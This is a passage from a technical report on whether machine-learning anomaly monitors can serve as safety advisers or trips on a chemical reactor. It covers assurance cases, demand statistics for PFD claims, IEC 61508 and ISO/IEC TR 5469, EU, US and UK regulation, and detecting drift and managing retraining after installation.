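Fusion research has gone further, because its faults develop too fast for people to handle. In a disruption, the hot plasma suddenly escapes control and can damage the machine. *Applications of Deep Learning to Nuclear Fusion Research* (2018) reports that APODIS, a learned predictor then in use at the JET machine in Britain, had a success rate of 85.38% and a false-alarm rate of 2.46%, and gave warnings an average of 350 milliseconds before a disruption. That is enough time for an automatic response but not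 for an operator. *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (2026) describes learned detection of beam instabilities as a future possibility at the SuperKEKB particle accelerator in Japan. It could allow the machine to dump its beam before a sudden loss damages the equipment.

Casters and fusion machines produce enough real faults for engineers to count how many a model catches, and a false alarm usually means only a slower cast or one lost experiment. The reactor would have to run for centuries to provide similar evidence, and each false alarm would cost $200,000.

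Learning programs can also help with automatic shutdowns without controlling them. *AI-Powered Safety* (Leonida, 2025) describes a Schneider Electric patent in which one learning program searches a simulated plant for dangerous failures while another tries out alarms and shutdowns in response. Engineers could use the results to improve an ordinary safety program.

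## Showing that the monitor is safe enough

Before the reactor's monitor goes into service, the company has to convince a safety assessor, and possibly a regulator, that the plant will be safe with it. The amount of evidence required depends on the monitor's job. An uncredited adviser only has to leave the plant no less safe than before, while a credited trip has to work almost every time the reactor needs it.

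### Building the argument

The National Academies, adapting international standards, define a system as safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates in that setting. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets such a standard. Its author starts from one broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until a test, a drawing or a calculation can support each one. The case also states the conditions it covers, such as one product made in one reactor.

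Dividing the claim exposes gaps in the evidence. Suppose the monitor detected 20 out of 20 cooling failures that engineers inserted into records of steady production. To conclude that it will detect the next real failure, the company must also claim that the inserted failures resemble real ones and that the next one will occur during steady production. An assessor can then challenge each claim separately.

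*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, suggests that a safety case for AI should cover ten "pillars": hazard analysis, specification, data, machine learning, verification, security, the algorithm's behaviour, human factors, maintenance, and law and ethics. It advises companies to consider them together. At the reactor, for example, a new thermometer changes the data, which may invalidate the alarm limit, the test results and the operators' training.

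Someone outside the project should review the case. Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* describes the independent reviews that IEC 61511 sets out for safety instrumented systems. A review is mandatory before start-up and at regular intervals during operation, for example every five years. The reviewers spot-check the main documents and interview staff. An uncredited adviser is not part of such a system, but a similar review would still be worthwhile.

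### The monitor as an adviser

For the adviser, the top claim is that adding the monitor does not make the reactor less safe.

| Narrower claim | Evidence | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor cannot change a setting or limit | Network drawings, and an attempt to send a command to the controller | The command gets through |
| False alerts do not crowd out ordinary alarms | No more than 26 false alerts in the six-month silent trial | Alerts cluster when operators are busiest |
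| Operators notice when the monitor stops | An engineer disconnects it without warning | A whole shift passes before anyone notices |
| Operators still respond to ordinary alarms | Drills with a fault and no alert from the monitor | Crews wait for the monitor |
| The plant keeps its other protections | A yearly review of changes to alarms, tests and inspections | Someone has deleted the low-flow alarm |

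*Illustrative case.*

The claim about ordinary alarms is the most likely to fail. An engineer can check the network connection in an afternoon, but operators' habits may change over the years after the assessor approves the case.

Drills can provide some evidence. If five crews each do six drills a year and nobody fails, the 30 successes support a failure rate below one in ten with 95% confidence. But people in a drill expect something to go wrong, so they will probably do better than on an ordinary night shift. The safety case should require new drills every year and state what happens if the results get worse, such as switching the monitor off until the crews have retrained.

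### The monitor as a trip

If the company instead wants credit for a tenfold reduction in risk, the top claim becomes that the monitor's trip makes the reactor safe in time after at least nine out of ten cooling failures. That is a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1 or less.

The model can't use all of that allowance. If the new trip has its own thermometer, logic and valve, with a combined PFD of 0.01, about 0.09 is left for the model. It may then miss at most nine in a hundred real cooling failures.

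| Narrower claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The hardware fails no more than once in 100 demands | Failure rates and yearly tests |
| The model recognises at least 91% of real cooling failures in time | Real, inserted and simulated failures |
| The new trip shares no sensor, power supply or valve with the existing one | Drawings and an inspection |
| Spurious trips average no more than one per decade | Live running with the trip disconnected |
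| Nobody can change the model without a review | Version records and access controls |

*Illustrative case.*

The second claim is the most likely to fail here. In the illustrative test, the monitor caught all 20 inserted failures during steady production but only 8 of 20 during feed changes. Even the perfect score is weak evidence, because a monitor that misses 14% of failures would still catch all 20 about 5% of the time.

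The claim about spurious trips is also hard to support. If spurious trips occur at random, the company would need about 30 years of live running without one to show, with 95% confidence, that they average no more than one per decade. A six-month trial without one shows only that there are probably fewer than six a year.

### How many demands prove a PFD

These figures come from a short calculation. If a protective function fails with probability PFD on each demand, its chance of handling *n* demands in a row is (1 − PFD)ⁿ. The company needs enough demands that a function no better than the claimed PFD would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect record:

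(1 − PFD)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − PFD), rounded up

| Claimed PFD | Demands needed with no failure | Time at one demand per decade | Demands needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 290 years | 46 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 2,990 years | 473 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 29,950 years | About 4,740 |

For small values, *n* is roughly 3 divided by the PFD. With the 0.09 left for the model, the reactor would need 32 real cooling failures, which would take 320 years.

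The formula assumes that the demands are independent, that they are typical of future ones and that the function stays the same. Retraining changes the function, so the count of demands has to start again with each new model. Choosing among models also makes the test less reliable. A model with a true PFD of 0.1 passes a test of 29 demands 4.7% of the time. If a company tries ten such models on separate sets of 29 demands, the chance that at least one passes is 38%.

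Minor upsets are more frequent. At twelve a year, the reactor would have 29 in about two and a half years. A perfect record on those would be evidence that the monitor handles minor upsets, but little evidence that it would handle a complete loss of cooling, which develops differently and leaves less time to respond.

Engineers can trust an ordinary trip without waiting 2,990 years because, besides pooling failure records from similar devices, they test the valve every year and read through the program that compares the temperature with 140 °C. With a learned model, tests cover only the faults that someone thought of, and reading a neural network's weights doesn't reveal which faults it will miss.

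Lundteigen cites a suggestion by Exida, a certification company, that a "proven in use" claim needs 30 million hours of operation across at least ten applications. Pooled experience from a thousand identical devices would reach that total in 3.4 years, while the reactor's single monitor would take about 3,400 years. She adds that a software upgrade can invalidate the earlier experience.

### What simulated demands can and cannot add

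A simulator can produce 2,995 cooling failures over a weekend, including some that would be too dangerous to try on the plant. The main international guidance on AI in safety functions, ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, encourages this kind of testing. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). In a simulated test, the tester always knows the right answer and can combine several faults at once. For the reactor, an engineer could simulate the cooling pump stopping during a feed surge while the thermometer drifts, a combination that might not happen in a century of operation.

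Simulation is especially good at finding weaknesses. If the model misses a realistic simulated failure, the company has learned something useful from a single case. A perfect score is less informative because it applies only to failures like the simulated ones:

overall miss rate = (share of real failures covered × miss rate for those) + (share not covered × miss rate for those)

Suppose the monitor detects all 2,995 simulated failures, which supports a miss rate below 0.001 for failures the simulator can reproduce. Suppose also that one real failure in twenty involves something the simulator leaves out, such as foaming, and that the monitor misses all of those. The overall miss rate could then be 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1, or about 5%. Simulating another million failures wouldn't reduce the 5%. To show from experience alone that the simulator leaves out fewer than one real failure in a hundred,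 the company would need 299 real failures, all of which the simulator could reproduce.

The mix of test cases also matters. Suppose cooling failures are equally likely at any time, and the reactor spends 5% of its time in feed changes. A random sample of 299 failures would include about 15 during feed changes, and at the miss rate in the earlier test, the monitor would miss nine of them. An engineer who simulated only steady production would not discover these misses. TR 5469 suggests including rare but serious events more often than they occur. This helps the engineer find weaknesses, but the engineer must then reweight the results before using them to calculate a PFD.

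TR 5469 also says companies should check that the simulator suits its purpose, can reveal the faults of interest, has correct code and matches real measurements. Engineers could fill the reactor with hot water instead of reactants, shut off the cooling and compare the readings with a simulation of the same test. Ten such runs would also test the thermometer, the data link and the valve, and reveal delays that the simulator leaves out, but they wouldn't show how a real runaway reaction accelerates.

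### What IEC 61508 says about AI

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies its approach to the process industry. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. IEC (2025) circulated a draft of the third edition for a vote, and the chipmaker Analog Devices expects the final version in late 2026 or early 2027 (*Desirable properties of software*). A company starting a project now should check which edition applies.

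In the 2010 edition, a table of software design techniques includes the entry "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, the standard makes no recommendation for or against AI at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" at higher levels. People often say that the edition bans AI, which goes further than the entry does. Lundteigen, for example, writes that the edition "does not permit" AI, although she explains that "not recommended" means the standard strongly advises against a technique and anyone who still uses it should justify the choice.

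The entry also refers to correcting faults, while a monitor detects them. That distinction won't help a company much, because the standard's general requirements are a bigger obstacle. Lundteigen identifies four that are difficult for AI. The software needs a correct specification, but a learned model has only its training data. The software should have no built-in design faults, but reviewers can't check a trained model as they check ordinary code. It should also be simple enough to understand and behave predictably on every demand.

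IEC 61511, last revised in 2016, provides no separate route for learned models. It covers safety programs written in the restricted languages of industrial controllers and refers companies that use a general-purpose programming language to IEC 61508.

Both standards require more than a low PFD. IEC 61508 also has requirements for design and testing, and it sets a minimum amount of redundancy. Lundteigen explains that this minimum exists partly because engineers can make a PFD look good by assuming optimistic failure rates. A monitor that responded correctly to 299 demands would still have to meet the design requirements.

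### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 gives companies a way to discuss AI that doesn't fit these rules. It is a technical report, so it offers information and sets no requirements. It sorts each use by how the AI affects the safety function:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | The monitor trips the reactor and gets credit for it |
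| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | The monitor checks the trip's thermometer for faults |
| B1 | Helps develop a safety function that can decide automatically | A model helps engineers design a fixed trip |
| B2 | Helps develop a safety function that cannot decide automatically | A model helps engineers design a safety alarm |
| C | Outside the safety function, but may affect it indirectly | The monitor alerts operators |
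| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | The monitor analyses copied data for a research project |

*The levels follow TR 5469. The examples are illustrative.*

An uncredited adviser probably belongs at level C rather than level D. TR 5469's example for level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. The reactor's alerts are meant to make the trip act less often, by helping operators restore the cooling first. If operators come to depend on the alerts, the trip may have to act more often.

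The other axis is how well engineers can check the technology. Class I covers AI that they can develop and review under existing safety standards. Class II covers AI for which those standards are not enough, but additional methods can make up for what they lack. In Class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk enough. A simple linear model can be Class I if an engineer sets its values by hand, or if the values are learned and people can analyse and verify them afterwards. Deep neural networks are more likely to be Class II or III.

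At the reactor, the heat balance would be Class I. PCA could arguably be Class I if it covers so few sensors that an engineer can compare every weight with the chemistry. With 42 inputs and 23 components, it has 966 weights, so Class II is easier to defend. According to TR 5469, there are no known suitable methods for Class III technology at any level from A1 to C, so a company that can't explain how it would check a large network should not use one as a level C adviser in the control room.

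At levels A1 to C, the same table allows only offline learning, during development. A rule that moves the alert threshold after each operator verdict could break that restriction even if the monitor only advises. The plant can avoid the problem by collecting the verdicts and having an engineer test and approve a new version from time to time.

### The draft that will follow TR 5469

A three-part technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to build on TR 5469. BSI, the British standards body, says AI and functional safety experts are writing it in a joint working group. Part 1 differs most from TR 5469 because it sets requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German record of that part, says it is for use alongside the existing functional safety standards. BSI's *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 2 as guidance.

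Part 3 of ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, gives examples. Its record lists it as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026, so it can still change substantially. In late 2026, a company can use the series to prepare for future requirements, but it should not tell an assessor that its monitor complies with TS 22440.

### Can anyone verify a learned trip?

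The National Academies raise the strongest objection. On ImageNet, a well-known image recognition test, a 5% error rate is considered excellent, while safety standards allow for critical subsystems with failure rates below one in a billion. They call this gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone".

That comparison exaggerates the difficulty for a chemical plant because it sets errors per image against the failure rate of the most critical functions. At SIL 1, which applies to many process trips, a model that missed 5% of real cooling failures could be accurate enough, but the company couldn't prove that its model's miss rate was that low.

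The National Academies' other objections apply fully to the reactor. Engineers can't trust a model on inputs unlike its training data, and current methods struggle to recognise such inputs. People also can't find the gaps by inspecting a large network. TR 5469 lists similar problems and adds that engineers can't test each safety measure separately. If they retrain the monitor with more examples of pump failures, it may get worse at detecting a stuck valve, so they have to repeat every test.

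Peter Ladkin, a specialist in safety-critical systems, thinks TR 5469 itself is flawed. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024), he argues that it treats an AI system as an "oracle", a store of knowledge that a conventional program consults. That description doesn't fit an adaptive controller, such as the neural network that NASA used to help fly a modified F-15 fighter. The network issued commands and kept learning in flight, so it was one of the main parts on which safety depended.

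His criticism is weaker against the published report because the passages he quotes differ from the final text, which attributes the knowledge to a model's learned parameters and defines "AI model". But the final text still offers little help with adaptive controllers, because its table rules out learning in service for anything that affects safety. The reactor's monitor fits the oracle description well, since a simple program gets an anomaly score from it and compares the score with a limit.

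To apply Ladkin's own test to the monitor, a company should find out which questions the system will put to the model in situations that could lead to harm, and whether the company can argue that the model answers them accurately. At the reactor, this means focusing on readings from the first minutes of a cooling failure, including during feed changes. Average accuracy over a year of normal operation is almost no evidence of accuracy on those readings. Ladkin also notes that experts disagree about whether to use statistics to evaluate safety software at all, so even a successful test of 299 demands might not satisfy every assessor.

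Supporters of bounded use accept most of these objections but argue that the safety claim can rest on conventional equipment around the model. The IET acknowledges a gap between AI methods and conventional good practice, and says companies will have to address it with "alternative safety arguments". TR 5469 favours an architecture that stays safe when the AI fails, rather than improvements to the AI alone. Analog Devices points out that even the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 says AI can support supervision "in a very efficient way" in a separate channel. The supervisor-and-backup design for the reactor follows this approach, because a fixed rule turns off the feed at 135 °C whatever the models predict.

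Bounded use has drawbacks too. TR 5469 warns that if the limits are too tight, the model ends up behaving like the limiter and adds nothing. The company would then have paid for a model when a fixed rule would do. The conventional protection must also be good enough by itself, so adding a model doesn't let the company spend less on that protection.

A company can sometimes avoid the dispute by using the model to find a rule. TR 5469 mentions that people can extract knowledge from a model and program it as ordinary software. Suppose the monitor's best alerts all occur when the valve is open, the feed is steady and the temperature is still rising. An engineer can program that pattern as a fixed alarm or trip and test it by the usual methods.

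For the reactor, the evidence supports the bounded approach. The company can make a reasonable case for an uncredited adviser within a year or two of testing, but it has no realistic way to prove a PFD of even 0.1 for a learned trip. That could change if many plants used the same model on the same reactor design and shared their records, or if engineers found a way to verify a model's behaviour directly.

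### EU law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has no special category for industrial monitors. As published in 2024, it defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. A safety component must meet the Act's strict "high-risk" requirements in either of two situations.

A learned monitor could be high-risk under the EU AI Act if it is part of a product that falls under certain EU safety laws and needs an assessment by an outside body. Those laws cover machinery, pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, among other products. A monitor could also be high-risk if it helps run critical infrastructure, which includes the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act's introduction gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example, so a water company's learned monitor could be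 high-risk even if a similar one at a chemical plant is not.

The reactor's fouling adviser probably falls outside both groups, but a trip is more likely to be covered. Under the Pressure Equipment Directive, 2014/68, devices that shut down equipment before it exceeds its limits are safety accessories and generally fall into the strictest category. A learned trip sold for that purpose is therefore likely to need an outside assessment and to count as high-risk. A company that builds a high-risk system for its own plant can also have the duties of a provider, which include managing risks, controlling the quality of training data, keeping logs and designing for human oversight.

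Those duties do not apply yet. Amendments in 2026 moved the start date for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for safety components of products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Legislators also reconsidered how the Act should apply to machinery, so machine builders need to read the amended text.

The Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside assessment of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and of similar systems built into machines. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A model that keeps learning in service is clearly covered, but one that stays fixed after training may not be. A manufacturer should settle this with the assessment body before designing the product. The regulation also requires software-based safety systems to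 record data about their safety decisions and keep it for a year. These requirements don't apply to a vibration monitor that only helps a crew plan maintenance and performs no safety function.

A harmonised European standard may eventually make compliance easier, because manufacturers could use it to show that they meet the law. A presentation at an ISA (2024) event shows a possible route to such a standard, from TR 5469 through TS 22440. Until one exists, manufacturers have to make more of the argument for compliance themselves. Whether or not they use AI, large chemical sites must also comply with the Seveso III Directive, 2012/18, which requires operators to take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents.

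### US and UK process-safety rules

The main US rule for hazardous chemical processes is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA's) process safety management standard, 29 CFR 1910.119. Several of its general duties would apply to a monitor at a plant it covers, although it contains no rules specific to AI. Before changing the technology or equipment, the employer must record the technical basis for the change and its effect on safety, update the operating procedures and authorise the change. The employer must also maintain alarms, sensors, interlocks and emergency shutdown systems, and document that equipment follows "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices".

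OSHA has accepted the American version of IEC 61511 as an example of good engineering practice for safety instrumented systems. A company that installed a learned trip would therefore have to explain why its design was as safe as one that followed the standard. The Environmental Protection Agency's Risk Management Program, 40 CFR Part 68, has similar requirements to protect people and the environment outside the plant. The joint guidance of December 2025 adds no legal duty.

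In Great Britain, the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 require operators of major-hazard sites to take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents. Operators of the most hazardous sites must demonstrate in a safety report that they have done so. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable, and in a prosecution the employer must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

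HSE applies these general duties to AI. It expects companies to assess the risks of any AI that affects health and safety and to put suitable controls in place, including against cyberattacks. According to the IET, companies normally demonstrate safety by following standards and recognised good practice, but where none exists they can argue from first principles. The IET recommends caution where the consequences could be severe and the evidence is uncertain. An operator who proposed to replace the reactor's 140 °C trip with a learned one would have to explain why keeping the fixed trip was not reasonably practicable, which would be very hard when the trip is already installed and working.

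## Keeping the monitor valid after installation

A safety case describes the plant, its instruments and the model as they were when engineers tested them, and all three change afterwards. A literature review, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs move away from the training data, from concept drift, in which the relationship between inputs and predictions changes. A summer with warmer cooling water than any in the reactor's records causes data drift. Fouling causes concept drift, because the same valve opening removes less heat than before.

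The review also explains that engineers often lack the true answers to check a monitor's outputs against once it is in service, so they look for signs of drift as a substitute for measuring performance. The reactor loses its cooling once a decade, so a monitor could stop detecting this fault years before anyone noticed.

### How a monitor fails in service

| Failure | Cause | Sign in the data | Speed | Response |
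|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor drift | An ageing or dirty probe | A growing gap from a second instrument | Weeks to months | Recalibrate the sensor |
| Frozen reading | A jammed gauge, or a link that repeats old values | The usual noise disappears | Immediate | Mark the reading invalid and repair it |
| Replaced or recalibrated instrument | Maintenance | One reading jumps at the time of a work order | Immediate | Check the calibration, then retest the model |
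| New feedstock or product | A production decision | Several relationships change together | Minutes to days | Suspend alerts until a tested model is ready |
| Ageing absorbed as normal | Retraining on data from worn or fouled equipment | Residuals grow only against an old model | Months to years | Inspect the equipment before accepting the change |
| Startup or another rare regime | Too few training examples | Many residuals rise at once | Minutes | Use separate limits or suspend alerts |
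| Lost or delayed data | A network or clock fault | Gaps, old timestamps or late responses | Seconds | Show the monitor as unavailable |
| Software update | Changed units, filters or column order | Odd or unusually smooth values after the update | Immediate | Replay a fixed test record, and undo the update if the scores change |
| Misleading shared sensor | The controller and the monitor read one faulty instrument | A steady reading while other measurements shift | Any speed | Compare with an independent instrument |

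Frozen readings need their own check, because a sensor stuck at an ordinary value can still agree with the others and may not raise the anomaly score. A healthy thermometer's readings always fluctuate a little, so four identical readings in a row, recorded to a hundredth of a degree, suggest that it is stuck, as the Buncefield gauge was. The check has to use raw readings, because a historian's deadband, which filters out small changes, also produces flat lines.

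When conditions change, a simple model may stay closer to the measurements than one with a lower average error. *Data-based Design of Inferential Sensors for Petrochemical Industry* (2021) compares soft sensors, models that estimate a quantity the plant cannot measure continuously, on a refinery unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. The existing model had three inputs and the largest average error, 0.121 compared with 0.104 to 0.110 for the newer ones. When operating conditions changed considerably near the end of the test, the newer models drifted away from the measurements while the old one stayed close. This was one episode on one unit, and the paper suggests that a constant correction would probably have fixed the newer models.

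Refitting a model to present conditions can also erase what it learned about earlier ones. *Monitoring multimode processes* reports simulations in which ordinary PCA lost most of its information about earlier operating modes after being refitted to a new one. The false alarm rate then exceeded 90% in one test and 20% in another. If a reactor makes a product twice a year and its model trains only on the last three months, the model will treat that product as abnormal every time.

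### A thermometer that drifts by 0.1 °C a week

Suppose the thermometer used to control the reactor reads 0.1 °C lower each week, and the monitor retrains every weekend on the past week's data. The controller keeps the reading at 120 °C, so the contents slowly get hotter.

| Week | True temperature | Residual with weekly retraining | Residual with a fixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120.1 °C | 0.1 °C | 0.1 °C |
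| 10 | 121.0 °C | 0.1 °C | 1.0 °C |
| 20 | 122.0 °C | 0.1 °C | 2.0 °C |
| 30 | 123.0 °C | 0.1 °C | 3.0 °C |

*Illustrative figures, ignoring noise.*

With weekly retraining, the residual stays at 0.1 °C, a quarter of the typical error of 0.4 °C, so no week stands out, whereas with a fixed model it reaches 3 °C, or 7.5 times the typical error. The fixed model has to estimate the temperature from other measurements, such as the flow and temperature of the cooling water, because a model that uses the thermometer's own recent readings would follow the thermometer's drift even without retraining.

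If the cooling fails in week 30, the contents start at 123 °C. The ordinary alarm sounds 5 minutes later, when the reading is 130 °C and the true temperature is 133 °C. A trip with its own accurate thermometer acts 8.5 minutes after the failure, so the operator has 3.5 minutes between the alarm and the trip instead of 5. If the trip shares the faulty thermometer, it acts at 10 minutes, when the true temperature is 143 °C. The relief valve opens 3.5 minutes after that, so if closing the feed valve and cooling the vessel takes 4 minutes, the trip acts too late to prevent the valve from opening.

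The error shows up in the cooling water flow. Hotter contents lose heat more easily, so the controller needs only about 1.1 kg of water a second to remove the usual 300 kW, compared with 1.2 kg before. An engineer who calculates heat transfer from the faulty reading gets 4.5 kW per degree, up from 4.3, which is higher than clean surfaces should give. But if real fouling lowers the figure at the same time, the two changes can cancel out, and neither problem is visible in the trend.

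With a longer training period, the model adapts to the drift more slowly. Once drifting data fills a 26-week window, each new week differs from the training average by 1.35 °C, which is easier to detect. But the model would also take months to adapt to a genuine change in the process.

A monitor that is no longer retrained can still be slow to detect sensor drift. *Multi-PCA based Fault Detection Model Combined with Prior knowledge of HVAC* (2019) added a 2.5 °C drift to two days of data from a building's temperature sensor. A fixed PCA model flagged only 111 of the 1,032 faulty samples, and its fault statistic did not stay above the limit until about the 900th. The sensor error would have reached 2.2 °C by then if it grew steadily. A method that combined several PCA models with knowledge of the building's equipment detected the drift on the first day.

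The simplest remedy at the reactor is to compare the control thermometer with the trip's thermometer. An alarm at a difference of 1 °C would expose the drift after 10 weeks. Two thermometers of the same type may drift together, so the crew also needs to calibrate them against a separate standard. Calibrating them only once a year would let the error reach 5.2 °C.

### Published measurements of decline

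Companies seem to publish very little about how their installed monitors get worse over time. The closest recent measurement comes from the SWaT water-treatment testbed, which is real equipment but not a working plant. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes a model trained on 2015 data, with its alarm threshold set for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, or about one false alarm every three hours at one reading every 10 seconds. On normal data from 2017, the rate was about 1%, or three to four false alarms an hour, and the same few sensors kept causing them.

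The researchers tried resetting the limit using the 2017 data and, separately, retraining the model on the same data. Both repairs kept false alarms at the chosen rate on data from 2019, but neither version detected the 2019 attacks well. An engineer who tracked only false alarms would have thought the repairs had worked. The 2019 sensor data cover just 11 attacks in two four-hour periods, too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. Attacks also differ from wear and other ordinary faults.

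Another weakness of this monitor in long-term use is that its score counts only sudden increases in the model's error. A slow drift, such as the thermometer's, would barely change the score.

Other recent figures come from simulations. *Staying Alive* (2025) simulated a refinery unit. When a valve leaked or the pressure drop increased, an unmaintained model's error was 10 to 100 times as large as in the other scenarios. Updating the model with each new reading took less than a second. Occasional retraining took longer but was about as accurate, because the process changed suddenly and then stayed the same. In *BALLAST* (2026), a study of industrial control security, a simulated model needed retraining once the performance of pumps or other actuators had drifted by about 15%. The researchers estimate that retraining would take two to four days but have not measured this.

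An update that improves a model's predictions can also hide a fault. If the model adapts to a leaking valve, it predicts the plant accurately again but no longer gives the maintenance crew a reason to check the valve.

### Watching the monitor itself

Before the model receives any data, software can check that each reading is present, recent, within its possible range and not frozen. These checks would find a stopped clock or a changed unit within a few readings, but not the drifting thermometer, because 120 °C is an acceptable value.

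Statistical tests can compare each day's readings with a reference period, but they also produce false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran five such tests for 30 simulated days on census data that had not changed. The population stability index, which compares histograms, raised a false alarm every day when given 50 samples a day, but on fewer than 2 of the 30 days when given 200. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, averaged less than one false alarm in the 30 days and detected up to 90% of the days on which Singh had introduced a shift. Singh reports that stricter thresholds greatly reduced false alarms, but the paper's tables list the same number with and without them.

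Neighbouring plant readings are related, which makes the KS test harder to apply. If the test treats the reactor's 2,880 daily readings as independent, it flags any gap above about 2.5 percentage points. But if the day really contains only 48 independent readings, one for each half hour, gaps of up to 20 points are ordinary, and the test will raise an alarm almost every day. An engineer should instead set the limit from the differences between known normal days. Testing more sensors also produces more false alarms, about two a day for 42 sensors tested daily at a 5% false-positive rate.

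The monitor's alert count is easier to follow. The reactor's agreed budget and its minor upsets add up to about five alerts every four weeks. Chance alone would produce more than ten alerts in about 1% of four-week periods, and none in slightly under 1%. Either result is a reason to investigate. A month without alerts can mean that the model has adapted to a fault or stopped receiving data. Weekly average residuals, measured against a fixed model, can reveal a slow change before it affects the alert count.

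Test signals check whether the monitor can still detect a fault. Once a shift, software can send data from a recorded cooling failure to a copy of the monitor and confirm that it raises an alert. Using a copy prevents operators from mistaking the test for a real fault. This replay tests the model and its alert limit but not the sensors. To test the sensors, an engineer can raise the temperature target by half a degree during quiet production and check that the thermometers, valve and water flow respond as usual. A thermometer that reads 3 °C low would still pass, because it responds normally to a small change.

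The plant also needs a rule for when operators should stop relying on the monitor. The reactor's display could change to "unavailable" if:

- the contents temperature, feed, water flow or valve position is missing or frozen for two minutes
- the control and trip thermometers differ by more than 1 °C
- operators start a product or procedure on which nobody has tested the model
- the latest test signal produces no alert
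- no new score reaches the display for 90 seconds

*Illustrative rule.*

The display itself has to check that the monitor is still running, because a crashed monitor cannot send a warning. The display should show the reason for any warning and the time it began, and return to normal only after ten minutes of good readings. Otherwise it may switch back and forth between warning and normal.

*Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) similarly recommends that software suspend its anomaly decisions when the operating regime changes, retrain on the new conditions and then resume. Doing this automatically would be dangerous at the reactor, because a serious fault can also change many readings at once. Alerts should stop for a new regime only if the operators or the production schedule confirm it.

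### Flehmig and Lundteigen's proposal

Niclas Flehmig and Mary Ann Lundteigen, of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, propose separating the tasks of watching a model, deciding what to do about it and changing it. This extends the designs in ISO/IEC TR 5469, in which one supervisor both watches the model's outputs and restricts them. They published the proposal with Shen Yin in 2024 as *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Systems during Operation*, and Flehmig outlined it that October in the slides by Myklebust and colleagues.

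| Part | Job | At the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Input guard | Checks the incoming data | Rejects missing or frozen readings |
| Monitoring component | Looks for outliers and drift, and measures performance | Compares the thermometer with a heat balance |
| Human supervisor | Decides whether to keep the model or return to conventional control | An engineer suspends the alerts |
| Updating component | Retrains and re-verifies the model offline, at the supervisor's request | Tests each new version on fixed records |

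*The jobs follow Flehmig and Lundteigen. The examples are illustrative.*

The slides also call for staff to tell the people responsible about system changes, such as new software that supplies the model's data. This would prevent some failures that are hard to diagnose from readings alone.

Requiring a person to start each update would prevent the automatic weekly retraining in the thermometer example, but the supervisor would still need evidence that doesn't come from the drifting thermometer. If the input guard, the monitoring component and the model all depend on it, they will all indicate that the reactor is normal. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) draws on IEC 61508 to require sufficient independence between a learned component and the mechanism that monitors it for safety. Engineers must analyse both failures that share a cause and failures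 that spread from one to the other.

The researchers have since developed parts of the proposal. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) applies it to AI systems that pursue goals with little supervision. Software first flags inputs unlike the training data. A person then uses tools that reveal the model's internal workings to help decide whether its output is unreliable and whether to switch to a fallback. The researchers caution that flagging every shift in the inputs can cause many false positives, because a robust model should handle some shifts correctly.

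That paper is conceptual and contains no experiment. Flehmig and colleagues included an input guard and a monitoring component in their 2026 design for a hydrogen-leak system, but they write that both still need to be implemented, and they leave updating out of scope. A company can use the proposal to assign responsibilities but has no operating results to rely on.

### Retraining and rollback

Engineers can retrain the model on a schedule or wait for a trigger. *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026), on soft sensors, lists daily or weekly retraining as an option for slow drift. Engineers can instead retrain after a measure such as the residual has exceeded its limit for several periods in a row. A trigger avoids needless changes, but it doesn't identify the cause. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) calls retraining "an error rather than a repair" when the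 cause is a faulty sensor.

Their software retrains the model only if it has detected drift, enough true answers have arrived and the model's performance has fallen. If there are signs of drift but the other conditions are not met, it alerts a person. Each new model goes through a two-stage trial, and the software returns to the old model if the new one does worse or the data turn out to be corrupted. After corruption, it blocks retraining until the data recover or a long waiting period ends.

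This policy's rank did not differ significantly from any other policy's across 13 data streams. When the scoring penalized retraining no more than a single wrong prediction, removing the trial, and with it the rollback, raised the score on 11 of the 13. Even on the stream designed to test corrupted data, the software did worse than policies that simply retrained. But the scoring treated every wrong prediction alike, and at a chemical plant a missed cooling failure matters far more than a false alarm, so the study is weak evidence for skipping the trial there.

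For the reactor, a retraining procedure could have six steps:

1. An engineer looks for the cause in the work orders, calibration records and production schedule. If a sensor is faulty, the crew repairs it and the model stays as it is.
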